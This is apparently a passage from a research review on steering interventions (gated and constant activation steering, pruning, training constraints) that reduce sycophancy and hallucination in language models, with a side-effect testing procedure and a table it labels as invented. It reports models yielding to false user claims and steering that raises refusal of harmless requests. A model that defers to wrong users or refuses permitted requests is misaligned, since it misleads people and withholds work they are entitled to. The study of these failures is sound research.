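Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, used separate gates for the two failures. In simplified form, their method changes an activation h as follows:

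h′ = h + a_H g_H d_H + a_S g_S d_S

For hallucination (H) and sycophancy (S), d is the steering direction, a is the maximum strength and g is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The gate values depend on whether the user's latest message contains a false claim or pressure. If a = 6 and g = 0.8, the intervention adds 4.8 times d. If both gates are 0, it changes nothing.

The researchers asked MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B questions about 200 patient records. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user insisted on a false answer in four increasingly forceful messages, the last of which cited a doctor. Each model had 600 such conversations, split equally among false claims, pressure and a mixture of both. Without steering, MedGemma eventually gave in during 570 of them. With gated steering, MedGemma held out longer in 551 conversations and gave in sooner in 12, while Gemma-3-12B held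 out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48.

Steering made the result worse in 2% of MedGemma's conversations and 8% of Gemma's, far fewer than it improved. Patterns of head activity associated with related behaviours, such as overclaiming and giving way, distinguished the harmed conversations from the improved ones with an AUROC of about 0.71 in both models. A gate based on a more accurate version of this signal could perhaps withhold steering when it is likely to make the result worse.

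Unlike most others in this field, the hallucination test measured whether the model accepted a user's false claim when the correct answer was in the patient record, rather than whether it invents facts when it has no answer. The two tests are so similar that an intervention that made the model reject whatever the user said would do well on both.

The researchers partly checked for this with 100 conversations in which they inserted a wrong answer and then asked the model to recheck the record. Gemma never rejected the information in the record, and MedGemma rejected it twice. The user never supplied the correct answer, so this test does not show how the models respond to a valid correction from the user. During MedGemma's rechecks, the hallucination gate averaged 0.99, close to its maximum, even though the user's complaint was justified.

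The experiment compared gated steering only with no steering, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the gates. Showing that would require comparisons with constant steering using the same vectors and with random vectors behind the same gates. The gates opened on only about 4% of ordinary questions for hallucination and 2% for sycophancy.

The results also give evidence on whether the two failures share a mechanism. The researchers scored how separate the failures were from 0 to 100, where 100 means fully separate. In Gemma, the score was 86 for the attention heads used but only 50 for the effects of steering, because steering against one failure often affected the other. In MedGemma, the scores were 98 and 79. Steering against one failure can therefore affect another that uses mostly separate heads. Pandey's experiments also showed that failures can share heads without sharing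 a direction.

### A procedure for testing side effects

To test interventions fairly, researchers first need to match their strength. Vectors of the same length may disrupt a model to different degrees, so Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount on unrelated prompts. At that level of disruption, random vectors produced on average 26.5% of an anti-sycophancy vector's effect in Qwen3-14B. Raj used similar matching and found almost no average effect from random vectors, so every new experiment needs its own random-vector control. For choosing between two interventions that work, matching them by benefit is more useful. Researchers can, for example, set each to halve sycophancy and then compare the side effects.

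The controls should include several random vectors, a vector for an unrelated trait, and one that makes answers more elaborate. The equivalent control for pruning is to remove random weights, as Orgad and colleagues did.

The tests should cover every failure under study, as well as over-refusal and general ability. Researchers should count right, wrong and declined factual answers separately, and sycophancy tests should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Researchers should also count improved and worsened answers separately, because the net change can hide harm. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports an experiment that steered a model to answer from a supplied text. Steering at one strength improved 10.2% of answers and made none worse, while a higher strength improved 11.7% and made 1.5% worse, for the same net gain of 10.2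 percentage points.

Ability tests can miss damage to skills they do not cover. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the drop in scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases.

Researchers should fix the layer and the strength before running the final tests on fresh prompts. In Raj's study, 40 of the 55 settings chosen under the 3-point limit still changed behaviour and preserved the model's general ability on fresh data. With a 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 did, though some of the other 15 may have failed because of the uncertainty of a strict test rather than real damage.

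Fresh prompts should include free-form questions if people will ask the model such questions. Raj selected the settings using two-choice questions, where steering worked in both directions. On free-form questions, steering still raised or lowered sycophancy as intended, but the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it.

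Finally, researchers should repeat the tests after any further training, not just check that the edit is still present. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with steering built into their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning left the edits in place, but in some runs the behaviour returned to what it had been before steering.

The table applies the procedure to an anti-sycophancy vector. **All the figures are invented.** Each is a percentage on fresh prompts, and the three kinds of vector cause equal disruption on unrelated prompts.

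| Measure | No steering | Anti-sycophancy vector | Random vectors | Elaboration vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 40 | 20 | 38 | 36 |
| Agrees with users who are right | 90 | 78 | 89 | 90 |
| Factual questions: right | 60 | 57 | 59 | 60 |
| Factual questions: wrong | 30 | 24 | 31 | 25 |
| Factual questions: declined | 10 | 19 | 10 | 15 |
| Harmful requests answered | 12 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
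| Harmless requests refused | 4 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Maths problems solved | 70 | 69 | 69 | 70 |

The vector reduced agreement with wrong users, wrong factual answers and harmful compliance. These three results alone are not enough to conclude that it changed a mechanism shared by sycophancy, hallucination and jailbreaks.

The other figures support a weaker conclusion. Agreement with wrong users fell by 20 points, but agreement with right users also fell by 12, so much of the change was a general tendency to disagree with users. Wrong factual answers fell by 6 points, but the elaboration vector also reduced them, by 5, which leaves almost no evidence of a specific link between sycophancy and hallucination. The number of right answers did not rise, so the model declined more questions without becoming more accurate. The rate at which it answered harmful requests fell by 5 points, but the rate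 at which it refused harmless ones rose by 9.

Suppose the developer then trains the model on customer-service conversations, and agreement with wrong users returns to 37% while refusal of harmless requests stays at 13%. The model would have lost most of the benefit but kept the over-refusal, and a retest of sycophancy alone would not detect the over-refusal.

### When each intervention is justified

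Constant steering is easy to try and undo, which makes it useful for experiments. It also suits failures that can occur in almost any answer. Deploying it is justified only if it has little effect on ordinary answers. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a way to reach a chosen amount of steering with the least overall disruption to the activations, but this may still change a particular behaviour, such as refusal.

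A developer should also check whether a prompt would work as well as steering. In the experiment on answering from a supplied text, the model followed the text 47% of the time with no intervention, 56% with a suitable prompt and 57% with steering. Training with direct preference optimisation worked better than either, raising the figure to 76%.

Gated steering makes more sense when a failure has a recognisable trigger, such as a user disputing a correct answer. If constant steering spoils 10% of ordinary answers, a gate that opens on 4% of them would reduce the share spoiled to 0.4%, assuming steering is equally harmful to those answers. A gate is less promising for confident errors about familiar subjects, because Cheang and colleagues found that these errors look much like correct answers inside the model. Gating can also slow a model down, and in Tripathi and colleagues' tests MedGemma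 took 1.85 times as long.

Training-time constraints, such as preventative steering and orthogonal updates, suit developers who already plan to train the model and can specify what must not change. *STR* (2026) combines the approaches by training a replacement for part of a feed-forward layer on examples of the desired change and of behaviour to protect. The user then needs no separate gate, but the training protects only what the developer thought to include, so the approach is a poor choice when the likely side effects are still unknown.

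Targeted pruning is the hardest intervention to reverse while a model is in use, so it is best reserved for abilities that a developer never wants the model to use, such as giving instructions for serious violence. The evidence that it works is strongest for harmful answers, but even there it has increased over-refusal. Sycophancy is a less suitable target because a model still needs to agree with users who are right.

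Sometimes no available intervention is worth its side effects. Raj's selection procedure allowed for leaving the model unchanged, and it did so in 32 of 56 cases under the 1-point limit on lost ability.
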